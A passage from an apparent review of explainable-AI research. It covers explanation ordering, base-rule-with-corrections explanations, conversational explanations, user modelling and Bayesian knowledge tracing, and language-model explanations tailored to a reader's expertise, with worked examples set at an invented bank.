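The order of ideas within an explanation may also matter. For example, it seems sensible to explain the baseline before the bars that depend on it. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tested the general principle in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* by teaching people to sort fruit by weight. Several of the researchers had also worked on the Island Game.

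Participants could not see the weights and had to compare two fruits at a time on a balance. In the merging task, they combined two ordered rows into one. In the sorting task, they put a single jumbled row in order. An efficient sorting method called merge sort works by merging short ordered rows into longer ones until everything is in order. Some participants learned merging before sorting, and others learned sorting first. Half of each group also got explanations of merging in words and pictures, based on rules that a program had learned.

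The analysis covered the 79 people, out of 124 recruited, who had middling scores on a reasoning test. People who had learned merging first were better at sorting (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on either skill, and they did not increase the benefit of learning merging first.

Ai and colleagues account for the benefit of order with the idea they used for the Island Game, in which a learner searches through possible sets of rules. Their conjecture is that learning a simpler concept first helps when

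u × ln(p) < (u + k) × ln(p + c)

Here u is the number of rules needed for the harder task once the learner knows the simpler concept, and p is the number of basic concepts involved. Without that knowledge, the numbers are u + k and p + c. The program needed three rules and eight concepts to describe sorting after it had learned merging, but five rules and six concepts if it started from scratch. The left side is 3 × ln 8, or about 6.2, and the right side is 5 × ln 6, or about 9.0. These correspond to 8³ = 512 and 6⁵ = 7,776 possible combinations. Learning merging gives a person more concepts to choose from, but it reduces the number of rules enough to make the search smaller.

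Forgetting may be a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. Everyone took the sorting test last. People who learned merging first went straight from sorting practice to the test, while the others had the merging lesson in between and so had more time to forget. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that a lesson's position can affect memory, but argue that people also changed their methods, which goes beyond remembering better or worse. Among those who learned merging first without explanations, the number who used something like merge sort at least once rose from two out of 20 in practice to nine in the test. With explanations, more people took up quick sort, a different efficient method.

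The experiment supports teaching simple concepts first when the harder ones build on them. It is less informative about AI advice, because the participants were learning a skill and had no recommendation to accept or reject.

In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) compared giving people explanations one at a time with giving them the same explanations together. They used DashAI, a program for building machine-learning models without writing code. Ten people produced and studied three charts one after another, and ten worked with all three at once. One chart showed how predictions changed with a single input, another ranked the inputs by importance, and the third showed how much each input contributed to the prediction for one case.

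The two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction (p = 0.38). With ten people in each group, the study had less than a 20% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, so the result is not evidence that the two formats work equally well. The study did not compare how well the groups understood the charts. Each group had five novices and five experts, too few to tell whether novices gained more from seeing the charts one at a time. The charts also answer separate questions, so studying one may not make the next much easier to understand, whereas learning merging first could make sorting easier to learn.

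### A base rule and its exceptions

An explanation can also start with a rule for ordinary cases and add corrections for unusual ones. Physics students, for example, learn Newton's mechanics for everyday speeds before they learn what changes near the speed of light. *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) applied this idea to a model that predicted house prices in King County in the United States.

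The model combined many decision trees and was too complicated to show to users. Bo and colleagues approximated it with a linear explanation, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

explained price = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

The inputs, x₁ to x₄, are the number of bathrooms, the living area, the grade and the age of the house. Each has a weight, w₁ to w₄, and w₀ is a fixed adjustment. This sum only imitates the system it explains, whereas the bank's scoring rule, which is the same kind of sum, is the system itself. A computer chose the weights to match the model's predictions as closely as possible, whether or not those predictions matched the real prices.

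One set of weights for every house is easy to learn but crude, so the method divides the houses into two groups and fits separate weights to each. It tries different cut-offs for each input and keeps the division with the smallest total error. Here the best cut-off was a living area of 2,500 square feet, and most houses were below it.

The incremental explanation keeps the weights for smaller houses, w, as a base and adds a correction, Δw, for larger ones, so each input has a weight of w + Δw for a large house. Two unrelated sets of weights would give people twice as many numbers to remember as one set.

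In Bo and colleagues' example, living area adds $95,000 per thousand square feet in a smaller house. For houses above 2,500 square feet, a correction adds another $120,000 per thousand, bringing the rate to $215,000. A house of 2,000 square feet gets 2 × $95,000 = $190,000 from its area, and one of 3,000 square feet gets 3 × $215,000 = $645,000. The higher rate applies to the whole area, not just the part above 2,500 square feet. On its own, this would make the explained price jump by $300,000 at the boundary, though other corrections, such as a lower fixed adjustment, can offset the jump.

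Corrections only save effort if there are few of them. The computer therefore chooses the weights that minimise

Σ(explained price − model's price)² + λΣ|Δw|

The first part adds up the squared errors over all the houses, so it measures how unfaithful the explanation is. The second part is a penalty that adds up the sizes of the corrections, weighted by λ (lambda).

A small correction Δw increases the penalty by λ × |Δw| and reduces the errors by roughly g × |Δw|, where g depends on how badly the base weight fits the larger houses. If g is smaller than λ, even a tiny correction adds more to the penalty than it takes off the errors, so the best correction is exactly zero and the reader has nothing new to learn about that input.

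Suppose the bank's system treated self-employed applicants differently. Two separate scoring rules would contain ten numbers, including each rule's starting points. If only the weight for income differed for them, a base rule with one correction would contain six.

Bo and colleagues compared this method with a single rule for all cases, separate rules for the two groups, and local explanations, which fit new weights around each case. The table shows how far each type of explanation was from the model's prediction on average, so lower numbers mean a more faithful explanation.

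| Explanation | House price | Heart disease risk (percentage points) | Fuel economy (miles per gallon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rule | $68,400 | 18.2 | 1.91 |
| Separate rules | $48,500 | 15.5 | 1.08 |
| Base rule with corrections | $53,800 | 15.7 | 1.11 |
| Local explanations | $32,400 | 8.9 | 0.53 |

The trade-off between detail and faithfulness is small here. Using corrections instead of separate rules added about $5,000 to the average error for house prices and made almost no difference in the other two tasks. Local explanations were much more faithful, but what people learn from one house's explanation may not apply to another house. In one of the paper's examples, living area has a negative weight, as if extra space made that house cheaper.

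In the main user study, 160 people each worked with one type of explanation. For each of 30 houses, they first saw only its details and estimated what the model would predict. They then saw the explanation and estimated again, and then saw the model's prediction. At the end, they tried to recall the weights.

Without the explanation on the screen, people who had learned a single rule or a base rule with corrections took 46.8 seconds on average to estimate a price, while those who had learned separate rules or seen local explanations took 55.7 seconds. The single-rule group missed the model's prediction by $270,100 on average, compared with $172,600 for the other three groups combined. With the explanation on the screen, these errors fell to $145,100 and $66,000. The average house cost $589,800, so even the more accurate groups missed by about 29% of the average price when working from memory.

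The best argument for the base rule with corrections is that it was in the faster pair of explanation types and among those that people understood more accurately. But the times of 46.8 and 55.7 seconds are averages for pairs of types, so they do not show how much faster corrections are than separate rules. Bo and colleagues had also predicted a different ranking.

The evidence that corrections are easier to remember is weaker still. One of 14 students in an earlier study said they would be, because there were fewer numbers. In the main study, people given corrections did not recall them significantly better than people given separate rules recalled theirs. They did better than people given the single rule or local explanations only at recalling the fixed adjustment, and recall of most other weights did not differ significantly. All four groups gave similar ratings for how helpful the explanations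 were and how easy the task was.

The results also come only from people who passed a screening test of whether they could read the table and apply the weights. Another 336 people failed, so the study leaves out many of those who might most need a gradual introduction. Bo and colleagues designed the method for novices and do not expect it to help domain experts much, but they did not compare the two groups.

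The study tested a layered explanation but did not spread the layers over time. The houses were a random mix of large and small, and for a large house the base weights and corrections appeared side by side. Unlike physics students, participants did not have to master the base rule before they saw the corrections. To test gradual delivery, researchers would have to give everyone the same rule and corrections, but let only some people practise with the rule before they saw the corrections.

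A course that spends its first hour on smaller houses could give people a misleading first impression of how large the model's errors are in dollars. Its predictions were off by about $103,000 on average for smaller houses and $213,000 for larger ones, no doubt partly because larger houses cost more. If early impressions last, as they did in the kitchen study, it would be better to include a few large houses from the start.

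### Explaining in conversation

In a conversation, the reader determines the steps by asking questions. Springer and Whittaker point out that people explain things to each other this way, asking about whatever is still unclear and correcting misunderstandings as they go. A chat is more flexible than a button that reveals the next layer, because the officer can ask only about the missed payment and mention what she already knows.

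*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, the 2025 loan-approval experiment by Gaole He and colleagues, compared explanations given in a chat with explanations shown on a dashboard. The chat could improve people's understanding of the system, and it increased their trust. But people relied too much on the AI with either format, and even more so when a language model ran the chat. The researchers suspect that both formats gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, meaning that they thought they understood the system better than they did.

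A conversation could easily produce that illusion. An officer who has asked four questions and got four clear answers may think she has examined the case thoroughly, when she has asked only about what occurred to her. She might ask why the income of the applicant who earns £34,000 is too low and get a correct answer that is unrelated to the clerical error. Beretta and Rinzivillo expect this kind of question because people tend to look for reasons that support what they already believe.

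The system could bring up the missed payment without being asked. But if it mentioned everything she might have overlooked, she would end up reading the full explanation. To choose what to mention, it would need some estimate of what she already knows.

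## How a system can estimate what a user knows

In computer science, a user model is a system's estimate of what a particular user knows. The idea comes from knowledge-based systems and is much older than today's machine-learning advice.

### Early systems that adjusted to expertise

*Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a prototype that explained medical reasoning to doctors and students. Users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. Every concept in a chain of causes had a complexity score, and the program normally mentioned only concepts that scored between the user's level and two points above it. It skipped simpler concepts as obvious and harder ones as too detailed, unless a separate score marked them as important.

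In one example, a user at level 3 asks how overactive parathyroid glands cause kidney stones. The program answers that they raise calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. When the user asks for more detail, it also mentions the breakdown of bone and the extra calcium in the urine. The user then switches to level 7 and asks about the bone, and the program describes the cells that dissolve bone and the chemical that activates them.

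This program varied how much it told people, but Paris (1988), in *Tailoring Object Descriptions to a User's Level of Expertise*, argued that readers with different knowledge also need different kinds of information. Adult encyclopedias and a manual for mechanics mostly described a device by its parts, such as a telephone's transmitter and receiver and the parts of each. Children's encyclopedias and a car manual for beginners instead explained how the device works. In a telephone, sound waves push a disc, which squeezes grains of carbon together and makes the current stronger. Experts can work out how a device functions from a description of its parts, but beginners often can't.

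Paris wrote a program, TAILOR, that could mix the two kinds of description. Its user model listed the objects a person already knew and recorded whether they understood basic ideas such as electricity. In the bank example, a list of factors would be enough for the loan officer, but the new analyst would need the process explained. Debt repayments leave less money to spare, so a drop in income soon leads to missed payments.

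Neither program inferred what the user knew. Wallis and Shortliffe thought a program should correct its user model, for example when someone asks about a topic they were assumed to know, but their experiments did not focus on this. Paris took the user model as given.

### Observing, updating, choosing and checking

In *Personalized XAI for AI-driven Personalization*, Conati, Verbert and colleagues describe the missing part as a loop in which the system observes the user, updates its user model and chooses an explanation to match. The system can then check the result and use it as a new observation.

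A tutoring program from Conati's group does all of this for hints, but not for explanations. It teaches an algorithm for problems in which many conditions must hold at once, and it compares each student's actions with patterns associated with good or poor learning in earlier students. *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) gives the example of a student whose actions matched none of the good patterns, but matched poor ones worth 432 of a possible 1,383 points. The program therefore predicted poor learning and chose the most important applicable hint, which was to press the reset button less often. It then monitored the student's next 40 actions. If a student ignores a hint, the program can repeat it more forcefully, such as by highlighting part of the screen.

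The bank's system could run a similar loop for the word "baseline". If the officer clicked on the word, the system would lower its estimate of the probability that she knew it and define it on the next chart. To check her understanding, it could ask her to predict the score of a new applicant. Her acceptance of the advice would be a poor check, because the system would come to favour whichever explanations persuaded her.

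### Where the evidence comes from

The easiest evidence to obtain is a user's declared role, which an employer already has on file. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, cite a study of a simulated system for managing a speech impairment, in which patients preferred less detailed explanations and clinicians more detailed ones. But knowledge varies among people in the same role, and some loan officers, for example, have degrees in statistics. Users' ratings of their own knowledge are specific to the individual, but they can be badly wrong, as in the income study by Khadar and colleagues.

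A short quiz is more direct. The system could show the officer a bar marked −16 for the applicant's income and ask, "16 points lower than what?" The officer's answer is good evidence of whether she understands baselines, but not of what else she knows, and she has to stop work to give it.

A system can infer something about users from the type of question they ask, without requiring extra effort from them. In the insolvency study by Arnold and colleagues, for example, junior and senior staff asked for different explanations. It is harder to tell what users know when they don't ask for an explanation. Bahel and colleagues asked nine students why they had never opened an explanation. Four had seen no need for one, three had not noticed the button and two had not wanted to be distracted.

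An officer's past decisions are plentiful but weak evidence of what she knows, because if she simply accepts good advice from the system, she will decide correctly without understanding it. Her decisions to overrule the system would be more informative, but only once the bank knows whether they were right.

A system can also use records of clicks and eye movements. In preliminary results from Conati and colleagues, 30 seconds of eye-tracking predicted with 68% accuracy whether students were good readers, and about two minutes of logged actions predicted conscientiousness with 85% accuracy. Neither reading ability nor conscientiousness is knowledge of the subject or of AI, and personality has so far been a doubtful basis for choosing explanations.

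### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Bayesian knowledge tracing uses a person's series of answers to estimate the probability that they know a concept. Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed it for tutoring programs in the 1990s. For each concept it needs a prior, which is the probability that the user already knows it, and two error rates. The slip rate is how often people who know the concept answer wrongly. The guess rate is how often people who don't know it answer correctly.

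Suppose the prior for "baseline" is 0.4, the slip rate is 0.1 and the guess rate is 0.2. Of 100 such officers, 40 know the concept and 36 of them answer correctly. The other 60 don't know it, but 12 of them guess correctly. That makes 48 correct answers, 36 of them from people who know the concept, so a right answer raises the estimate to 36 ÷ 48 = 0.75. Of the 52 wrong answers, only four come from people who know it, so a wrong answer lowers the estimate to 4 ÷ 52, or about 0.08. As a formula, the estimate after a right answer is

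prior × (1 − slip) / [prior × (1 − slip) + (1 − prior) × guess]

and after a wrong answer it is

prior × slip / [prior × slip + (1 − prior) × (1 − guess)]

The result becomes the prior for the next question.

To decide whether to include a definition, the system also needs to know how bad each mistake is. If p is the estimate, it should include the definition when

(1 − p) × harm of leaving it out > p × harm of including it

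Let p be the estimated probability that a loan officer already knows a term. If leaving out a needed definition is as bad as including an unneeded one, the system should include the definition whenever p is below 0.5. But an officer who misreads the chart may refuse a good borrower, while one who reads an unneeded definition loses a few seconds. If leaving out a needed definition is four times as bad, the system should include it whenever p is below 0.8.

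| Answers so far | Estimate | Include definition if mistakes are equally bad? | Include definition if leaving it out is four times as bad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | Yes | Yes |
| Right | 0.75 | No | Yes |
| Right, right | 0.93 | No | No |
| Wrong | 0.08 | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong, right | 0.27 | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong, right, right | 0.63 | No | Yes |

The full method also accounts for learning between questions. If reading the definition has a 0.3 chance of teaching the concept to someone who doesn't know it, the estimated probability that an officer knows the concept after giving a wrong answer and reading the definition rises from 0.08 to 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.3, or about 0.35. The system would therefore show her the definition again next time.

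By the same formula, a correct loan decision is weak evidence that an officer understands baselines. Suppose that officers who understand them decide correctly 80% of the time with the system's advice, and those who don't do so 70% of the time. A correct decision raises the estimate only from 0.40 to 0.43.

The method suits tutoring, where students answer many questions and the program can work out the error rates from a large number of answers. A bank with 20 officers would have to guess the rates. The basic version also assumes that people never forget, and that knowing one concept doesn't make someone more or less likely to know another. Wallis and Shortliffe, by contrast, thought that people who know one concept often know related ones. They suggested that a doctor who knows the detailed biochemistry of one part of the hormone system probably knows it for the other parts too.

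### Hints for students who ignore explanations

Most experiments with adapted explanations have adapted them to something other than tested knowledge. One example is the tutoring program's explanations of its own hints. *Toward Personalized XAI* compared 24 students who had opened these explanations with 17 who could not see any. The students with explanations trusted the hints more and found them more helpful, but did not learn significantly more. They gained 49% of the marks still available to them, compared with 45% for the others.

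The researchers then tested whether the effect of explanations depended on any of 11 student characteristics. Less conscientious students seemed to learn more with explanations and more conscientious ones seemed to learn less (p = 0.035), but 11 independent tests have about a 43% chance of producing at least one result with p < 0.05 by luck. Better readers also found the hints less confusing with explanations, while weaker readers found them more confusing, which is plausible because the explanations contained so much text.

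Bahel and colleagues built on these findings by recruiting only students who scored low on both conscientiousness and enjoyment of demanding thought, since such students seemed to need the explanations but tended to ignore them. The adapted version kept the wording of the explanations but opened the first page automatically with each hint. Students who tried to close it within 27 seconds had to confirm that they wanted to.

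The 20 students with the adapted version looked at the explanations for an average of 34 seconds per hint, compared with 7 seconds for the 16 students with the original version. They also gained 70% of the marks available to them, compared with 20%. This difference is almost three standard deviations, far larger than is usual in research on teaching, so the study needs repeating with more students.

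Even if the gain is real, it doesn't show that explanations should depend on personality. Every student in the experiment had the same two traits, so opening the explanation automatically might help other students too. To find out, the researchers would have to test both versions on conscientious students. They also measured the traits beforehand with questionnaires, so the program didn't estimate them.

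### Selecting what fits the user's own reasoning

In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) adapted explanations to what people considered relevant. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with help from an AI, which highlighted the ten words that most influenced its own judgment. In the adapted version, a second program predicted which of these words the reader would find irrelevant and turned them grey.

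In the first experiment, with 118 people, the second program learned from each person's own comments on ten sample reviews. People felt they understood the AI better and found it more useful, but also found the work more mentally demanding, probably because of the time spent commenting. Accuracy did not improve significantly.

The second experiment used one set of preferences for all 161 people, based on a majority vote of earlier participants. On randomly chosen reviews, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 81.8% and overreliance fell from 44.4% to 31.5%. These results do not show that a group's preferences are a better guide than an individual's, because Lai and colleagues tested individual preferences only on a fixed set of 20 reviews, two of which caused many of the mistakes. The group's preferences did not help on that set either.

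The improvement on random reviews fits the theorems of Chen and colleagues, because people's judgements about words added information from outside the model. When the AI was wrong, the share of highlighted words that supported the right answer rose from 35.9% to 43.5%.

Hiding what the reader considers irrelevant could be dangerous at the bank. If the system deducted points for an applicant's postcode, an officer who thought postcodes irrelevant would see that bar turn grey, even though she ought to question it. Lai and colleagues suggest the opposite for people looking for faults in a model, which is to highlight the reasons those people would find surprising.

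### Contrasting the AI's choice with the user's likely choice

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations that address the mistake a person would probably make. In the experiment, 628 people chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for invented characters. For Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible, the AI recommended pilates. An ordinary explanation listed everything in its favour, including that it is low-intensity and that people can do it indoors. The contrastive explanation said that many people would choose resistance training, which is better for building muscle, but that pilates does much more for flexibility.

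To produce such explanations, the researchers used two models that scored each exercise for intensity, goals and preferences. One model's weights were based on an expert's choices and the other's on lay people's choices. The lay model predicted the most likely wrong answer. The system then used the expert's weights to compare that answer with the AI's recommendation, and explained only the points on which the two differed.

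Participants answered five questions without help, 14 with their version of the AI, and then another five without help. The table shows the average results, adjusted for how well people did at the start.

| Help during the 14 questions | Correct afterwards, without help | Correct with help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a predicted choice | 47% | 56% |
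| Contrast with the person's own choice | 43% | 57% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 41% | – |

People who saw explanations contrasting the AI's choice with a predicted choice scored significantly higher on a test immediately after practice than those who saw ordinary explanations. The difference was 0.4 of a question out of five, and how long the benefit lasts is unknown. Accuracy while people had the AI's help did not differ significantly. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 58% of the time with either explanation. Buçinca and colleagues point out that the alternative was also wrong in these cases, so the comparison did not help people find the right answer.

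The user model here describes an average person, but one group got explanations based on each participant's own choice, which they had to make before seeing the AI's advice. These participants did not learn significantly more than those whose choices the system had only predicted. They also felt less competent and less in control, perhaps because the AI kept correcting them. The comparison does not cleanly test individual adaptation, because this group saw the explanation later, and those who had already agreed with the AI got an ordinary explanation.

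Buçinca and colleagues expect this approach to be most useful when there are several options. For example, if the bank could offer a smaller loan as well as approve or refuse the full amount, its system might explain to the officer why it recommends a smaller loan when most of her colleagues would have refused. She would also learn something about her colleagues' habits, which the bank may or may not want.

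### Ordering an explanation by the user's history

*Learning from How Users Interpret* (Munduku and Negre, November 2026) provides the best evidence for adapting to individuals. In the study, 122 people described in writing how they interpreted four offers, such as a mobile-phone plan and a cleaning service. Each offer came with six facts, including the price, how to get access and when it was available. A program identified which kinds of fact each person mentioned and measured how prominent each kind was.

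Later, the same people read recommendations for a film, an exhibition, a cooking workshop and a concert. Each explanation had six fixed sentences, and only their order changed. One order began with the kinds of fact the reader had emphasised before. Another used a different participant's history, and a third used the average of everyone else's. For the fourth, a language model chose the order using the reader's history and details of the recommendation. Each person saw all four orders, one for each recommendation, and answered two questions from memory after each.

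| Order of the sentences | Correct answers | Accepted the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's own history | 86.5% | 39.3% |
| Another person's history | 66.0% | 41.0% |
| Average of the others | 63.9% | 45.9% |
| Language model with the reader's history | 73.0% | 45.9% |

The order based on the reader's own history did significantly better than each alternative. The comparison with another person's history is especially useful because the procedure was identical and only the match between the explanation and the reader differed. The hint and film-review experiments had no such comparison. People understood or remembered more, but acceptance did not differ reliably between the orders. None of the recommendations had a right answer, so the study could not test whether people made better decisions.

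A gain of 20 percentage points is surprisingly large for reordering six short sentences that people had on screen for about 40 seconds. The gain also varied across the four recommendations, and for one of them the language model's order did better than the reader's own (78.3% compared with 73.4%). Munduku and Negre do not know what caused the benefit. Because readers answered from memory, the order may have helped them remember the facts rather than understand them.

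The histories also recorded what people emphasise rather than what they know. An officer who always writes about employment may know a great deal about it or just care about it. Munduku and Negre mention 2025 work by Gebellí and colleagues that comes closer to modelling knowledge. In that work, robots adjust their explanations using a record of the concepts a person has already encountered.

### When the estimate is wrong

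Research on teaching allows a rough estimate of how accurate a user model must be to be worth using. Suppose that half the users are novices and that the effects of strong support in the meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues (0.505 standard deviations for novices and −0.428 for knowledgeable learners) also hold for AI explanations, which is far from certain. If everyone must get the same version, full explanations are then slightly better on average than short ones.

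A system that adapts will help the knowledgeable users it recognises and harm the novices it mistakes for experts. If it classifies a proportion q of each group correctly, its average gain over giving everyone the full explanation is

½ × [0.428q − 0.505(1 − q)]

Compared with not adapting at all, a system that is always right would gain 0.21 standard deviations. One that is right 68% of the time, like the eye-tracking prediction of reading ability, would gain only 0.06, and one that is right less than 54% of the time would do worse. If four in five users are novices, the system has to be right about 83% of the time to do as well as not adapting.

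An officer may never notice that the system has overestimated her knowledge and left out a definition she needs. But if it defines a term she already knows, she may find that patronising or begin to doubt herself. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) warn in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* that explaining something people already understand can wrongly suggest to them that they might not understand it.

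Some mistakes happen because the system doesn't update its estimate of the user. In the study by Bahel and colleagues, seven students dismissed the message asking them to keep reading. Four of them had already spent more than 27 seconds on the explanations earlier in the session, but the program didn't take that into account.

Starting estimates based on a group can turn into stereotypes. Suppose the bank's system started at 0.1 for officers over 55 and 0.4 for everyone else. After one right answer, the estimate would be 0.33 for an older officer and 0.75 for a younger one. With a cut-off of 0.5, the older officer would still get the definition, although both had given the same answer. Another right answer would raise her estimate to 0.69, but she would have no opportunity to give one if the system never asked her again and showed her only simple explanations.

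### The burden of quizzes

If a ten-question quiz takes a loan officer 150 seconds and then saves ten seconds per file, the officer makes up that time after 15 files. A loan applicant reads only one explanation, so the quiz would take more time than it would save.

A system can reduce the burden by asking only questions whose answers could change the explanation. With the error rates above and a cut-off of 0.5, a question about baselines is worth asking if the system estimates a 0.4 probability that an officer knows what a baseline is, because it would leave out the definition after a right answer and include it after a wrong one. If the estimate is already 0.95, a wrong answer would lower it only to 0.70, and the system would still leave the definition out.

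The kind of question also affects how much a system learns about a user. Lai and colleagues asked some people to list the words they found important and others to agree or disagree with words that the AI had highlighted. People in the first group listed about 11 different words on average, mostly positive ones, while those in the second approved about 52. Because the program had so few words from the first group, it sometimes turned useful words such as "best" grey for people in that group.

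Letting users correct the system takes less of their time than a long quiz. Wallis and Shortliffe designed their program for doctors and students, who could change their level or ask for more detail at any point, so they could fix a wrong starting level with one extra request. This works only for people who realise that they need more detail, so the bank should still define "baseline" for any officer it is unsure about.

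## Explanations written by language models for a particular reader

Paris had to write rules for each difference between TAILOR's descriptions for beginners and for experts. A language model, a program that generates text in response to written instructions, can attempt the same adjustment once the instructions describe the reader. Tailored explanations therefore take little work to produce, but the text may miss the requested level, and people may like an explanation that does not improve their understanding.

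### Telling the model who the reader is

The simplest prompt (the instructions given to a language model) states the reader's level. In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to act as an expert and answer "why" questions for adults whose education had ended at elementary school, high school or graduate school. They also told it to leave out ornamental words, because its elementary-level answers tended to include details such as children playing in the park.

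Other prompts spell out how to write for each kind of reader. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, wrote such a prompt for an assistant that answers questions about business software. It asked for basic but more detailed explanations for novices, with little jargon and step-by-step directions, and for deeper knowledge, brevity and jargon where appropriate for experts. The model did not always follow these instructions, so the researchers tested 15 additional ones on 150 real queries. With the best of these, the text became easier or harder to read as requested 76% of the time, compared with 53% before.

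A program can also choose the instructions. Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Prompt*, describe COMPASS, which explains work plans for teams of robots and people. It fills four gaps in a standard prompt: the reader's profile (AI expert, domain expert or non-expert), the level of detail, the tone and the format. For each option, it estimates how likely readers with that profile are to accept the explanation:

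r = (accepted + 1) / (accepted + rejected + 2)

It then gives the option a value of

5 + 15 × κ × r^0.88

where κ (kappa) is 1 if the option suits the reader's estimated attention and understanding, 0.75 if it partly suits them and 0.5 if it does not. In the paper's example, AI experts had accepted 29 explanations written as a paragraph and rejected 8. That makes r = 30 ÷ 39, or 0.77, and a value of at most 16.9. After 34 acceptances and 57 rejections, r fell to 0.38 and the value to at most 11.3, so COMPASS switched to a step-by-step list. It learns which explanations readers accept, and these may not be the ones they understand best.

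A prompt can describe an individual reader instead of a type of reader. In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) surveyed people about their health knowledge, habits and background. They gave language models each person's profile, either as a list of facts or as a short first-person life story. In other versions, the prompt included what the same reader, or similar readers, had wanted to know about an earlier topic. Some readers also questioned a chatbot, which then wrote a summary based on the conversation. Questions add information that a profile lacks, because the topics people knew about were often not the ones they wanted to learn about.

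At the invented bank, a prompt for the loan officer might contain the figures from the bar chart and the words "twenty years in lending, no statistics". A suitable sentence about the applicant's debts would be, "A typical applicant owes £3,000 and scores 58 points, and this applicant's larger debts take 9 points off that." For the analyst, it might be, "Her debts take 9 points off the baseline. £12,000 is a lot to owe on £30,000 a year, because repayments leave little to spare if her income falls." The officer can judge a debt but needs the baseline explained, while the opposite is true of the analyst.

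### What changes in the text

Joshi and colleagues measured how GPT-4's answers to 13,392 questions changed with the level given in the prompt. The table shows the averages. Less common words are those outside the 2,000 most common in English. The reading ease score, a standard measure based on word and sentence length, is higher for easier texts.

| | Elementary school | High school | Graduate school |
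|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 4.6 | 7.1 | 8.5 |
| Words per sentence | 18.4 | 19.2 | 20.0 |
| Less common words | 43% | 49% | 55% |
| Reading ease | 53.8 | 45.5 | 34.7 |
| Answers that describe a mechanism | 55% | 57% | 64% |

An answer describes a mechanism if it explains how something happens (a flower sheds pollen because its pollen-bearing tips dry out) rather than what it is for (reproduction). Answers for higher levels described more mechanisms, used more unusual words and were much longer.

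However, the sentences stayed almost the same length, and even the elementary answers were about as hard to read as a high-school text. GPT-4 adjusted in the right direction but not far enough for the least educated readers. A small version of DeepSeek R1 hardly adjusted, averaging 34.4, 34.6 and 31.0 for reading ease at the three levels.

### Whether the text suits its intended reader

Joshi and colleagues tested whether people notice such differences by asking them to guess the intended level of GPT-4's answers to 400 questions. Three people judged each answer, and the majority judgment matched the intended level only about half the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Most answers seemed to be for high-school readers.

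For 40 of the questions, the researchers also collected answers from the web, and people identified these answers' level 79% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4 because the researchers chose the web texts for their level, taking them from a forum for simple explanations, general websites and research papers. Two researchers had to agree on each choice. The result does show that people can recognise the levels when the texts really differ.

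The version of GPT-4 in this study dates from June 2023, but Vázquez and colleagues got similar results with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five computer scientists read 72 explanations and judged whether each was written for an AI expert, a domain expert or a non-expert. They were right 49.8% of the time for a construction project and 62.4% for a farming one. In the farming case, they recognised 90% of the explanations for AI experts but only 23.3% of those for non-experts, fewer than they would have by guessing.

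The test's design may partly explain this. The researchers generated every combination of profile, detail, tone and format, so half the explanations for non-experts came from prompts that also asked for a formal, technical tone. A rater who thought one of these was for an expert was arguably right about the text. All five raters also knew computer science, so they may have been poor judges of what a non-expert finds easy.

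Intended readers also had trouble with the level of detail. In a separate survey about the construction plan, 12 of the 19 people who read a highly detailed explanation described it as a summary. All 32 participants then chose the detail, tone and format they wanted and got a new explanation. Fourteen rated its level of detail higher than before, 12 rated it lower and six gave the same rating. Ratings for format improved more often, with 16 higher and six lower. Readers evidently differ in what they mean by "detailed", so a prompt that asks for a detailed explanation may not produce the level of detail a particular reader wants.

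Joshi and colleagues also asked readers whether an answer contained anything new to them and whether they could connect it with something they already knew. They counted an answer as informative only if readers said yes to both. For example, an answer about why the sky is blue might mention the "solar zenith angle" without defining it. The term is new to a reader with high-school physics, but they can't connect it with anything they know.

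GPT-4's answers were informative about 20% less often than the web texts, in relative terms. Physics graduates found an informative answer at their own level for only 19% of the questions, the lowest share of any group. The test is demanding for experts, because even a well-written answer fails if they already know what it says. It also relies on readers' own reports, so it does not show whether they understood the answer correctly.

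### Better scores with personalised health summaries

Chan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on comprehension. Fifty people without medical training each read summaries of six reviews of medical research. Experts had written three of the summaries for the general public. For each of the other three reviews, participants asked a chatbot at least three questions, and the language model GPT-5.2 then wrote a summary for them. Average comprehension scores were 9.03 with the expert summaries and 9.83 with the personalised ones, a gain of 0.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39). Twenty-seven people scored higher with the personalised summaries and 13 scored lower.

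The expert summaries set a high standard for comparison. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues in which people understood summaries written by humans better than those written by language models, although they rated both about equally.

But personalisation may not have raised the scores. People discussed each review with the chatbot before they read its summary, so they went over the material twice. The summaries also differed in length and style, and everyone read the expert ones first. To isolate the effect of personalisation, researchers would have to let everyone talk to the chatbot, then give some people a summary based on someone else's questions. Munduku and Negre did something similar when they ordered sentences by another reader's history.

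In the study, education, health literacy, familiarity with the topic, age and sex did not predict how much people gained, though 50 participants are too few to rule out a modest effect of any of these.

People also rated each summary on nine qualities, including how simple it was and how well it matched their knowledge. The personalised summaries got higher ratings on all nine, by an average of 0.29 points on a five-point scale. But people who gave higher ratings did not score higher on the questions, and no correlation between ratings and comprehension was larger than 0.08 in either direction. With 50 people, the true correlation could still be as high as about 0.35, but even then ratings would be a poor substitute for a test.

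### What personalisation cost in accuracy

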